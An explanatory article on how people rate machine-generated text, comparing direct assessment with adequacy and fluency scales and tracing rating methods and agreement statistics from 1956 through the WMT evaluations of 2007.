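# Asking people to rate generated text: direct assessment compared with adequacy and fluency scales

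## What raters are asked, and how their answers are checked

Human evaluation of generated text means asking people to judge text written by a computer program, such as a translation, a summary, or a reply in a conversation. Researchers use the judgments to decide which of several systems is best and to test automatic metrics, which are programs that score text without a human reader. The judgment is usually a rating, where a person reads a text and picks a number or a label for it.

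Adequacy is how much of the intended meaning a text conveys. Fluency is how well formed and natural the text is in its language, regardless of its meaning. Researchers can ask raters to score the two separately, or ask a single question about meaning or overall quality.

Ratings by people are becoming less common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) and found human evaluation in 43% of those from 2025, down from 51% in 2020. By 2025, 46% of papers used a language model as the judge. In machine translation, only 26% of papers included human evaluation, although researchers in that field have done most of the work on how to collect ratings.

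Much of that work comes from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that began as a workshop in New York in 2006, according to the proceedings of WMT (2025). Its organisers publish texts to translate, research groups and companies submit their systems' translations, and people judge them, as they still do under the rules for WMT (2026).

### Rating the text or testing its reader

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) distinguishes intrinsic methods, which evaluate a text by itself, from extrinsic methods, which measure how it affects people doing a task. For example, a furniture company could evaluate a machine translation of its assembly instructions intrinsically, by asking someone to read it and rate how clear it is, or extrinsically, by giving a customer the translation and a box of parts and seeing whether the shelf stands up.

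Extrinsic evaluation is closer to what users of the text want, but someone has to carry out the task the text is meant to support, which probably explains why it is rare. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) counted 173 papers, of which 153 had only intrinsic human evaluation, seven had only extrinsic, and 13 had both. It attributes the imbalance to cost and simplicity. Ratings of adequacy, fluency and overall quality are all intrinsic.

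### One sentence, three translations

A German notice on a shop door reads "Die Apotheke schließt heute um sechs" ("The pharmacy closes at six today"). Here are three English translations with invented scores out of 100. The last two columns show how two people might answer a single question about overall quality.

| Translation | Adequacy | Fluency | Overall, from a rater who needs medicine | Overall, from a rater who teaches English |
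|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy opens at six today. | 25 | 100 | 20 | 75 |
| The pharmacy shuts itself today at the six o'clock. | 90 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| The pharmacy closes at six today. | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Raters give the good translation full marks on all three questions. The wrong notice scores lower than the good one on adequacy but, correctly, the same on fluency. The two overall raters rank the flawed versions in opposite orders, and neither has made a mistake, because nobody told them how much a wrong verb should count against a translation. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) notes that holistic questions in general leave the exact criteria to the rater.

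Averaging the answers to the two questions doesn't solve the problem, because the wrong notice would score 62.5 and the clumsy one 60. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues instead compare systems on adequacy first, and use fluency to break ties and as a diagnostic tool. They put adequacy first because a system could produce perfectly fluent text unrelated to the source.

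A separate fluency question still leaves some guesswork. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reviewed earlier translation studies and found that raters almost never received a proper definition of fluency, so they had to decide for themselves whether "the six o'clock" was a minor or a serious error.

### The choices behind the labels

"Direct assessment" and "adequacy and fluency" sound like two answers to one question, namely how many things to rate. Studies that carry the two labels often differ in several other ways as well. The main choices are these:

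- The number of questions. A rater may answer one, or one each for adequacy and fluency, either side by side or in separate sessions.
- The wording. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) raters judged how accurately a text conveyed "the semantics of the source text". An older scale, which *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) criticises as vague, offered labels such as "much meaning" for an adequacy score of 3 and "non-native English" for a fluency score of 3.
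- The scale. It may have four, five or seven labelled categories, or it may be a slider from 0 to 100.
- The number of texts on the screen. Graham and colleagues show one at a time, because a translation that appears next to an excellent one is likely to lose points. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes a compromise in which the rater sees one text at a time but receives every system's version of the same input.
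- The text to compare with. Raters who see the source must know both languages. Raters who see a reference translation, made by a human, need only one, but they may favour wording that resembles the reference. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) prefers the source for this reason. For fluency, raters can do without either.
- The raters. They may be professional translators, or crowd workers, whom researchers pay per task through an online platform, usually without checking their expertise.

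*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form on which researchers can record details like these one by one. According to the copy of the form in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), any quality criterion can in theory be combined with any mode of evaluation, such as scoring texts one at a time or comparing them. Studies mix these choices freely. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), for example, used separate English surveys for fluency and adequacy. Both had four levels and showed six sentences per screen, but only the adequacy survey included a reference.

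It is hard to compare rating methods across studies that differ in several ways. For example, one study might use a slider, one adequacy question and crowd workers, while another uses five categories, two questions and professionals. If the raters in the second study agreed with each other more, any of the three differences could be the reason.

### Two meanings of "direct assessment"

Direct assessment (DA) originally meant a method of collecting adequacy and fluency ratings, rather than an alternative to them. Graham and colleagues had raters move an unnumbered slider to show how far they agreed with a statement. For adequacy, the statement was "The black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text", where the gray text was a reference translation. For fluency, it was "The text is fluent English", and raters saw only the translation.

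WMT tried both sliders in 2016. Direct assessment became its main method in 2017, and Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, describes that version as a 0–100 score for adequacy. In this second sense of the term, raters answer one question, about meaning, on a slider. Some writers use the term even more loosely. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a paper on a tool for running evaluations, defines direct assessment only as a scale from 0 (poor) to 100 (perfect), without saying what the rater should judge.

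Direct assessment is an alternative to adequacy and fluency scales only in the second sense of the term. Even then, raters judge adequacy but not fluency.

### Do raters agree?

If two raters give the same text very different scores, at least one score is a poor measure of the text. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same answer. Intra-rater agreement is how often one rater gives the same answer when shown the same text again.

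A raw percentage flatters the raters, since two people who clicked at random would sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of texts on which the raters agree. P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete.

For example, suppose two raters score the same 100 translations from 1 to 5, and each gives ten 1s, ten 2s, twenty 3s, thirty 4s and thirty 5s. The probability that both give a 1 by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Adding the probabilities for all five scores gives P(E) = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.24. If the raters agree on 62 of the translations, κ = (0.62 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.50.

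Kappa does not measure how far apart the two scores are in each of the other 38 pairs. As Graham and colleagues note, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. The table compares two invented pairs of raters who use the five scores exactly as often as in the example.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 62 | 62 |
| Disagreements | 38 times 4 against 5 | 20 times 1 against 5, 18 times 2 against 4 |
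| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.88 | −0.20 |
| Kappa after merging 1–3 and 4–5 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Kappa is the same for Pair A, who nearly agree about everything, and Pair B, who contradict each other. Weighted kappa distinguishes them because it penalises a disagreement more when the two ratings are further apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for ordered scales.

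The last row shows that kappa also depends on the number of categories. The raters' judgments are the same, but using two categories instead of five doubles kappa for one pair and cuts it by more than half for the other. This makes kappas from five-point and seven-point scales hard to compare, and a higher value doesn't necessarily mean the raters were more careful. The same thing happens with real data. In *TADDLE* (2026), two people gave 90 peer reviews scores out of five and came within one point of each other on 96.7% of them. Their agreement was 0.73 with squared distances, 0.56 with plain distances, and 0.64 after merging the scores into two groups.

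Kappa also drops when raters put nearly all the texts in one category, which becomes more likely as systems improve. If two raters each call 95 of 100 translations good and agree on 92 of them, kappa is only 0.16.

Kappa doesn't work for slider ratings, because even a careful rater will rarely choose exactly the same point twice. Researchers instead check whether raters' scores rise and fall together, or whether a rater gives a repeated text roughly the same score.

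### Harsh and lenient raters

Raters who agree about which texts are better may still use different parts of the scale. For example, a lenient rater might give three translations 60, 80 and 100, while a harsh rater gives the same three 20, 40 and 60, so 60 is the lenient rater's lowest score and the harsh rater's highest.

The usual remedy is to standardise the scores. A z-score is the distance of a score from that rater's own mean, in units of that rater's standard deviation:

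z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The lenient rater's mean is 80 and the harsh rater's is 40, and both have a standard deviation of 20 (computed with n − 1, as WMT does). Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1, which removes the disagreement.

The same six scores could also have come from two equally strict raters who scored different translations. One happened to receive three from a good system and gave 60, 80 and 100, while the other received three from a poor system and gave 20, 40 and 60. Standardising again produces −1, 0 and 1 for both raters, but here it erases a real difference between the systems. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the raters differed in strictness or the translations differed in quality. Knowles makes this argument about WMT, where raters seldom had time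 to score the same texts, and shows how much a text's standardised score can depend on the other texts the same rater scored. Among scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a raw 50 has a z-score of 0. Among 0, 25, 50 and 75 it becomes 0.39, and among 25, 50, 75 and 100 it becomes −0.39.

Evaluators can give every rater the same number of texts from each system, as Microsoft's did in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), so that a harsh rater lowers all systems' scores equally. They can also have all raters score one shared set of texts and calculate each rater's mean and standard deviation from that set alone. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined such sets from WMT 2022, each with up to 100 texts, and argued for using them.

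In the same data, some raters used most of the slider, while others kept to its seven tick marks, as if it were a seven-point scale. One gave 100 texts only five different scores, all between 83 and 87. Z-scores can't correct for this, because standardising shifts and stretches a rater's scores but doesn't change the shape of their distribution.

### Consistent and still wrong

Agreement and standardised scores both concern reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. A rating can be reliable without being valid, which means measuring what it is meant to measure. *How we do things with words* (2019) and *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) both draw this distinction.

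Suppose ten people rate the pharmacy notices for "quality" but read only the English. All ten give "The pharmacy opens at six today" a score of 95, and they do so again a week later. Their ratings would pass any test of agreement. But they have judged only fluency, so anyone who uses their ratings to choose a translation system could choose one that tells customers the pharmacy is open when it is closed. This risk grows as programs write better. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* notes that the errors of recent language models tend to be in the content, where a superficial read may miss them.

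Careful raters can also make mistakes if they can't see the surrounding text. Knowles and Lo describe a 2019 study of English–Russian subtitles by Voita, Sennrich and Titov, in which raters first judged sentences one by one and then saw consecutive sentences together. In 7% of the pairs, the raters judged both sentences to be good translations on their own but bad when read together.

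## 1956 to 1994: meaning and readability are rated separately

Miller and Beebe-Center (1956), in *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, had bilingual judges compare a translation with its original and give it a single score for quality. Zero meant no better than having no translation, and 100 meant the best translation imaginable.

Machine translation was still crude, so they simulated it by hand. They wrote each word of four short French and German summaries on a card, with its possible English equivalents on the back. The simplest version used the first equivalent on every card. For other versions, editors who had not seen the original either picked the best equivalents or rewrote the passage in normal English. The French ratings averaged 25 for the unedited version, 35 for the versions with selected words and 68 for the rewritten ones. The German averages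 were 25, 25 and 43. The judges complained bitterly about the task, and they disagreed so much that these differences were barely significant.

The editors who rewrote the passages had essentially the same information about the originals as those who picked words, so mainly the English improved. One French sentence is about a layered atmosphere reflecting sound. Picking equivalents produced the ungrammatical but correct "a atmosphere stratified must always reflect and therefore produce echoes". An editor who rewrote the text from the first equivalents alone produced a fluent sentence, "one must always think of the echoes that are produced", but got the meaning wrong because the French verb can mean either "reflect" or "think". Over the two French passages, this kind of rewriting averaged 54 and word-picking 38, although word-picking did better on one passage.

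Miller and Beebe-Center then asked a second group to rate the translations without seeing the originals. The second group's ratings correlated closely with the first group's, especially for German. The judges who had the originals seem to have rated mostly fluency, although they were told to compare the two texts.

Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, asked raters a narrower question. Technical staff at Bell Telephone Laboratories read single sentences from a Russian engineering journal, translated either by people or by an IBM program, and marked each as clear, unclear or meaningless. Their instructions were to judge meaning, not grammar. This worked better, and different groups of raters put the machine-translated sentences in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.9.

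Pfafflin thought the narrower question was part of the reason, because raters no longer had to decide how much style and grammar should count. But any of her other changes could also have helped. She had switched from passages to sentences, from 101 possible scores to three categories, and from bilingual judges to engineers who saw no Russian.

Her raters' judgments also depended on what else they read. They called 49% of the machine-translated sentences clear when they saw only machine translations, but 39% when human translations were mixed in. The share of human-translated sentences they called clear rose from 77% to 91% with mixing.

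A clear sentence can still be a wrong translation, so Pfafflin also tested comprehension with 41 multiple-choice questions. Readers averaged 32.7 correct answers with human translations and 28.4 with machine translations, while people who had read nothing averaged 14.6. When readers could look back at the text, the scores were 34.1 and 32.2, and the difference was no longer significant. She found no reliable relationship between clarity ratings and test scores, though she had rated fewer than half of the sentences in the test.

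### Carroll's two scales

John Carroll of Harvard also used single sentences but asked two questions about each. He ran his experiment for ALPAC, a committee that advised US government agencies on machine translation. The committee's 1966 report ended substantial American funding of the field for about twenty years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes Carroll's results as the main basis for the committee's judgment of machine translation.

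*An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) uses two questions, one about intelligibility and one about fidelity. Fidelity is an older name for adequacy. Intelligibility is close to fluency but also includes how easily a reader can work out what a sentence means.

To build the intelligibility scale, Carroll sorted about 200 translated sentences into nine piles. He re-sorted them until the sentences in each pile seemed alike and the steps between neighbouring piles seemed equal. Psychologists call this the method of equal-appearing intervals. He then wrote a description of each pile as the label for that score. A sentence rated 9 reads like ordinary text and has no flaws of style. At 5, the reader can get the general idea only after considerable study, and at 1, the sentence seems impossible to understand however long the reader studies it. The equal steps matter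 because an average is hard to interpret if going from 2 to 3 is a bigger improvement than going from 7 to 8.

Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Raters first took what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original and rated how much information it added, so a high score meant low fidelity. They gave the original a 9 if it reversed the meaning they had understood, a 1 if it added nothing, and a 0 if it contained less information than the translation.

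The texts were six English translations of a Soviet book about cybernetics, three by people and three by computers. Carroll drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all, and made six sets. Each set contained all 144 sentences, with a different translation of each sentence in each set, so no rater saw two versions of the same sentence. The sentences were in random order, which removed the context.

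Three monolingual and three bilingual raters scored each set, for a total of 18 monolinguals and 18 bilinguals. The monolinguals were Harvard science students who knew no Russian. They compared each translation with a careful English version that two Harvard Slavic scholars had prepared for the experiment. The bilinguals could read scientific Russian and compared each translation with the original. After an hour of practice, every rater did three sessions of about 90 minutes. In each session, they scored 48 sentences for intelligibility while timed with a stopwatch, then scored the same 48 for informativeness.

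The monolinguals' mean scores for intelligibility appear in the report's appendix:

| Translation | Mean intelligibility (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, quick | 8.21 |
| Human, quick, by another translator | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

All three human translations scored significantly higher than all three machine translations. The weakest translation in each group was also significantly worse than the other two. However, some individual machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones.

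The monolinguals agreed with each other more than the bilinguals did. The variance between raters of the same sentence was 1.41 for monolinguals and 1.75 for bilinguals on intelligibility, and 3.08 and 3.27 on informativeness. This was encouraging for anyone short of bilingual raters, and crowd workers later made the same kind of comparison. But Carroll had chosen the monolingual students for their high verbal test scores and knowledge of science, and had not screened the bilinguals for either, so the groups differed in more than their knowledge of Russian.

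### Two ratings that nearly coincide

Carroll regarded intelligibility and fidelity as conceptually independent. But when he averaged over raters and sentences, the two ratings gave almost the same information. Intelligibility and informativeness added up to about 10, so a translation's score on one scale predicted its score on the other.

The way he measured fidelity probably accounts for some of this. Readers who can't understand a translation will learn a lot from the original, even if the translation contained the right information in garbled form, so poor intelligibility tends to lower the fidelity score too. The choice of translations also matters. Three of the six scored above 7 for intelligibility and three below 6, so any measure on which the machines did clearly worse would have correlated strongly with intelligibility. Reading time was one such measure, even though it doesn't measure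 fidelity. Machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate.

The two scales did part on some sentences. The careful English version of one was "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton." Three monolinguals rated each of these translations:

| Translation | Intelligibility | Informativeness of the original |
|---|---|---|
| However, each machine is far from being called an automaton. (published human translation) | 8.33 | 5.67 |
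| However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine. (machine, program A) | 7.00 | 2.00 |

The human translator's sentence is easier to read but has the wrong meaning, and only the second scale showed that. The opposite happened with a machine translation containing the words "a right to call the given mechanism by an automatic device". It scored only 5.33 for intelligibility, but raters learned nothing new from reading the original, which scored 1.00 for informativeness.

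Carroll concluded that intelligibility ratings alone would usually be enough. With 36 sentences and three raters for each, the mean rating would have a standard error of about 0.17, small enough to distinguish between most translations of practical interest. He still recommended collecting informativeness ratings too, in case a translator or program tended to produce clear but unfaithful sentences.

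### Replacing the panel of translators

The terms "adequacy" and "fluency" became a standard pair in evaluations for ARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense also known as DARPA. In 1991 ARPA began funding three translation systems that were built on very different principles and translated from different languages: CANDIDE from French, PANGLOSS from Spanish and LINGSTAT from Japanese. The evaluators needed measures that would suit all three.

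In DARPA's 1992 evaluation, panels of professional translators graded the systems' output for errors of syntax, vocabulary, style and spelling, on a scale that the US government used for human translators (White, 1992, *The DARPA Methodology*). Other people took a multiple-choice comprehension test.

The panels didn't last. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that it was very hard to find enough experts who could spare a week or more, and even harder to get them to agree. The grading scale had seemed attractive because it wasn't designed for machine translation. But the systems made so many errors that the organisers had to change the scale's limits, which could introduce the bias they had wanted to avoid.

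Ratings of adequacy and fluency by people who knew only English replaced the panel. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this method by having nine such people rate translations from the 1992 evaluation. The panel had needed 26 minutes per passage, while rating adequacy on a five-point scale took 11 minutes and rating fluency took four.

They also compared how well each method separated the systems, using what they called an F-ratio:

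F = variance of the systems' mean scores / mean variance of the scores within each system

Suppose three systems each translate three passages and score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4; 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6; and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their means are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which have a variance of 0.04. The variance within each system is 0.01, so F is 4. If the first system had scored 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with the others equally spread out, the means would be the same but F would drop to 1. A higher F-ratio indicates a more sensitive measure, meaning that the differences between systems are larger relative to the scatter of their scores. (The F statistic in a standard analysis of variance is also multiplied by the number of scores per system, so the usual tables don't apply here.)

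The panel's F-ratio was 2.153. On five-point scales, the F-ratio was 4.136 for adequacy and 3.301 for fluency. On a three-point scale, it fell to 1.329 for adequacy but rose to 3.583 for fluency, so the best number of categories depended on the question. The trial was small, with six scores per system, and non-professional translators produced the English texts used as the standard for adequacy.

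A measure can also be sensitive without being valid. If one system was always wordier than another, counting the letters in each translation could produce a very large F-ratio without measuring quality.

### Fragments for meaning, sentences for fluency

For the adequacy rating, the organisers divided a professional translation into bracketed fragments, usually of 5 to 20 words. Evaluators saw these on the left of the page and the system's translation, in ordinary paragraphs, on the right (White and O'Connell, 1994, *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*). They rated how much of each fragment's meaning they could find in the system's translation, from 1 (absent or almost incomprehensible) to 5 (all of it). As with Carroll's scale, a translation could therefore lose marks for adequacy because it was hard to read.

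*MT Evaluation* (2001), a set of slides about the programme, includes part of a rating sheet for a translated text about a funeral. For the fragment "Reporters had received a program of the service", the system produced "The journalists had receipt a program of the ceremony", which is bad English but has the right content. For "There was considerable security", it produced "The security was important", and the evaluator has to decide how much of the meaning this keeps.

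The organisers chose fragments to avoid favouring one kind of system. They thought systems based on linguistic analysis might do better on whole clauses, and statistical systems on shorter strings of words.

The same evaluators rated the fluency of each sentence's English from 1 to 5, without a reference translation. They saw each sentence in its paragraph, and from 1994 they were also supposed to consider whether it made sense in context.

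The organisers converted the ratings for each passage to a scale from 0 to 1:

Adequacy = sum of (rating − 1) / (5 − 1) for all fragments / number of fragments

If four fragments receive 5, 4, 2 and 1, they contribute 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the passage scores 0.5. Fluency is calculated the same way, but with sentences instead of fragments. In 1993 the organisers divided the mean rating by 5, which made 0.2 the lowest possible score, so the 1993 scores cannot be compared directly with later ones. Under the new formula, CANDIDE's 1993 fluency score of .580 would be .475, which is lower than its January 1994 score of .524.

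### The January 1994 evaluation

By January 1994 thirteen commercial and institutional systems had joined the three research systems. The evaluation used 20 news articles in each source language. Thirty evaluators each spent a day with a book of 16 translated passages, answering comprehension questions first, then rating fluency and finally adequacy. Together they produced 23,060 data points: 3,000 answers to comprehension questions, 6,744 fluency ratings and 13,316 adequacy ratings.

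No evaluator saw two translations of the same article, and each translation appeared in only one book. This spread the work widely but left no way to check whether two people would give the same translation the same ratings. White and colleagues found that scores depended significantly on the evaluator, the text, its subject and its place in the book.

Three fully automatic systems translated from Japanese, and their results were odd:

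| System | Comprehension | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINGSTAT | .509 (highest) | .114 (lowest) | .147 (lowest) |
| NEC | between the other two | .211 (highest) | .223 |
| SYSTRAN | .386 (lowest) | between the other two | .223 |

LINGSTAT's average adequacy rating was only about 1.6 out of 5, but its readers answered half the questions correctly. If its lead on the questions was real, someone who wanted to find facts in Japanese news would have chosen the wrong system by looking at the adequacy and fluency scores, even though the two agreed.

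LINGSTAT's lead over SYSTRAN in comprehension may have been due to chance. Each system's score came from about 120 answers, of which roughly 61 were right for LINGSTAT and 46 for SYSTRAN. Even if the answers were independent, this difference would just miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. But one person answered all six questions about a passage, so the answers weren't independent and the evidence is even weaker.

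The F-ratios support the same conclusion. Across the research systems' output, they were 7.466 for fluency, 4.892 for adequacy and 0.756 for comprehension. Each passage had six comprehension questions, compared with about 17 sentences to rate for fluency and 30 fragments for adequacy, so chance had more influence on its comprehension score. The F-ratios for fluency and adequacy may also be inflated, because the research systems translated from different languages. Some of the variance between their means could reflect how much harder Japanese was to translate than French.

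Even a reliable lead in comprehension scores would not prove the adequacy ratings wrong, because a translation can preserve the six facts that the questions cover and lose most of the rest. It would then deserve both a high comprehension score and a low adequacy score. Which score mattered more would depend on what the reader wanted from the article.

The measures mostly agreed about the other languages. In translation from French, XLT came first on all three measures. In translation from Spanish, SPANAM was always first and PANGLOSS always last. Across the whole series of evaluations, *MT Evaluation* reports correlations of .97 between adequacy and comprehension, .89 between adequacy and fluency, and .76 between comprehension and fluency. White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, concluded that all three shared a "common kernel" of quality. He suggested keeping fluency and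 dropping either adequacy or the comprehension test, which were the two most alike.

Some of the agreement may have arisen because the evaluators in January read the same passages in all three parts, so their impression of a text in one part could have influenced their ratings in the next. The organisers gave them different texts in each part of the August 1994 evaluation to prevent this.

White (2001), in *Predicting Intelligibility from Fidelity in MT Evaluation*, also used the August data to compare adequacy and fluency for individual texts. Across about 1,800 translations, the two rose together, but "with wild variation along the way". Reeder and White (2003), in *Granularity in MT Evaluation*, said that the two did not correlate well at the level of single texts. Later studies with five-point scales found a correlation again.

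In the August 1994 data, translations with high fluency also had high adequacy, but those with high adequacy were not always fluent. Good English was therefore a fairly safe sign that a system had got the meaning right.

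## 2005 to 2012: five-point scales are tested and give way to ranking

NIST (2005), the US government's standards institute, kept ARPA's two questions in its own evaluations of translation from Arabic and Chinese into English. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which supplies language data to researchers, had refined the scales and gave every score a label:

| Score | Adequacy: how much of the reference's meaning the translation expresses | Fluency |
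|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

*Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics* (Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, 2007) describes how the LDC used five-point scales. The raters were typically college students who spoke English natively and had little training for the task. They worked through one translated document at a time, rating each segment, usually a sentence, for fluency without a reference and then for adequacy against one. ARPA's evaluators had looked for one short fragment of meaning at a time, but the LDC's raters gave the whole segment a single adequacy rating, so they had to weigh a lost phrase against the rest of the segment.

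### Five translations on one screen

Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, used the same labels for the first WMT evaluation, which covered translation between English and French, German and Spanish. They had no money for raters, so volunteers, including the groups that had entered systems, gave about 180 hours. Nobody rated a system from their own institution.

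The procedure was very different from the LDC's. Raters saw five systems' translations of one sentence side by side and scored each one for adequacy and fluency. Giving all ten scores took two minutes on average, or 24 seconds per translation. At the LDC, a segment took about three minutes, one for fluency and two for adequacy.

Koehn and Monz chose this display because they wanted to compare systems, and they found that raters used the scores to rank the translations. If one translation is perfect, another has slight flaws and a third has more, a rater tends to give 5, 4 and 3. If all three are muddled but one is better and one worse, the rater tends to give 4, 3 and 2. A 4 can therefore mean a nearly perfect translation or the best of several muddled ones.

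To correct for raters' shifting standards, researchers subtracted each rater's average score for a sentence from that rater's individual scores for it. Like converting to z-scores, this can also remove real differences in quality.

Raw scores were more useful for some comparisons, such as those between kinds of text. The average raw adequacy score across all systems was 3.58 for European Parliament speeches, the kind of text most systems had trained on, and 3.08 for political editorials. Koehn and Monz drew the sentences at random, so harsher raters probably don't explain the gap. If people had only ranked the five translations on each screen, the average rank would have been the same for both kinds of text.

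Raw scores were less useful for comparing languages. Translations from English into German averaged 3.65 for adequacy and those into French averaged 3.16, although German is usually harder for machines. Different people had rated the two languages, and Koehn and Monz concluded that the averages reflected the raters' behaviour.

Individual raters' averages ranged from 2.33 to 3.67 for fluency and from 2.56 to 4.13 for adequacy. With 300 to 400 scores per system, either scale could distinguish only about half of system pairs with 95% confidence. Halving the number of scores would have reduced the share to about 40%.

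Almost all the raters had trouble keeping to a consistent standard, and almost all wanted to rank translations in future. They found long sentences nearly impossible to judge. A few wanted to split adequacy into two questions: whether the translation covered all the source words, and whether it had the same meaning, including connotations. Koehn and Monz recommended ranking, though they had not yet measured how well raters agreed on either task.

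### The 2007 test

Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, made that measurement at the next WMT evaluation. They added Czech to the languages and recruited more than 100 people, including participants in the competition, volunteers and a few paid raters. In 330 hours, these people made over 81,000 judgments in three tasks:

- Scoring. Raters gave each translation an adequacy score and a fluency score on the LDC's scales. This produced about 17,800 scores of each kind.
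- Sentence ranking. Raters ordered whole translations "from Best to Worst relative to the other choices", with ties allowed. This produced another 17,800 judgments.
- Constituent ranking. A program picked out phrases of 4 to 15 words in the source sentence and highlighted the matching part of each translation. Raters ranked only the highlighted parts, which produced about 27,700 judgments.

In every task, the screen showed the source sentence, a reference and up to five translations. The ranking tasks also had five buttons for each translation, running from worst to best, so ranking differed from rating mainly in what the buttons meant.

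Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, gives an example from French, about two countries that are a laboratory needed for the internal working of the EU. Three of the translations contained these phrases:

- "a laboratory necessary for the internal workings of the EU"
- "a laboratory for the internal workings of the EU"
- "a necessary laboratory internal workings of the EU"

One translated phrase reads well but lacks "necessary", and another has "necessary" but lacks "for". A rater scoring the first has to decide whether it keeps "most" or only "much" of the meaning, while a rater ranking the two has to decide which omission is worse.

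To measure agreement, Callison-Burch and colleagues showed each rater 10% of the items twice and drew 40% from a pool that all raters shared. They calculated kappa for the scales in two ways. The absolute version counts an agreement when two raters give a translation the same score. The relative version takes two translations of the same sentence and counts an agreement when both raters rank them in the same order or both tie them. If one rater scores the two translations 5 and 4 and another scores them 3 and 2, the raters agree in the relative version but not in the absolute one.

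| | Different raters: share agreeing | Different raters: kappa | Same rater twice: share agreeing | Same rater twice: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, absolute | .400 | .250 | .630 | .537 |
| Adequacy, absolute | .380 | .226 | .574 | .468 |
| Fluency, relative | .520 | .281 | .690 | .535 |
| Adequacy, relative | .538 | .307 | .696 | .544 |
| Sentence ranking | .582 | .373 | .749 | .623 |
| Constituent ranking | .693 | .540 | .825 | .738 |

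The figures for constituent ranking leave out phrases that the systems had translated identically, on which agreement is trivial.

Later papers don't always quote the same rows. *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2012) reports the relative kappas for adequacy, .31 and .54. *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2010) reports the absolute ones, .23 and .47.

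Scoring a translation for both adequacy and fluency took 26 seconds on average, while ranking took 20 seconds for a sentence and 11 for a constituent. Because ranking was faster and more consistent, Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that it replace the scales.

### How strong was the case for ranking?

The kappa for sentence ranking was .12 to .15 higher than the absolute kappas for the scales. These kappas are not directly comparable, because choosing the same one of five labels is harder than putting two translations in the same order. The relative kappas are a fairer comparison, and the kappa for ranking was only .07 to .09 higher than those. Out of 100 pairs of translations, two people agreed on about 58 when they ranked and on 52 to 54 when they scored.

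*Manual Metrics*, an online guide to the literature, lists a separate 2007 paper by Vilar, Leusch and colleagues that also found higher agreement when raters compared systems in pairs. So comparing systems probably did improve agreement, but by less than the most often quoted figures suggest.

The size of the lead also depends on how much agreement to expect by chance. Callison-Burch and colleagues assumed 1/5 for absolute scores and 1/3 for orderings, as if raters used all the categories equally often. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) pointed out that people who click on five buttons at random will tie two translations only one time in five. Each of the two possible orders then has a probability of 0.4, so chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.36. In the 2010 data, raters tied 16.8% of pairs, which gives a chance agreement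 of 0.374. With that value, the 2007 kappa for sentence ranking would drop from 0.373 to about 0.33.

The same correction would lower the scales' kappas too. If chance agreement were .24 instead of .20, for example, the absolute kappa for adequacy would drop from .226 to about .18. Ranking would probably still have had higher kappas.

It is harder to say why agreement rose because, as Graham and colleagues note, the move from scoring to ranking changed more than one thing at once. Raters answered one question instead of two, and they put translations in order instead of placing each on a scale. One of these changes could have reduced agreement while the other increased it by more.

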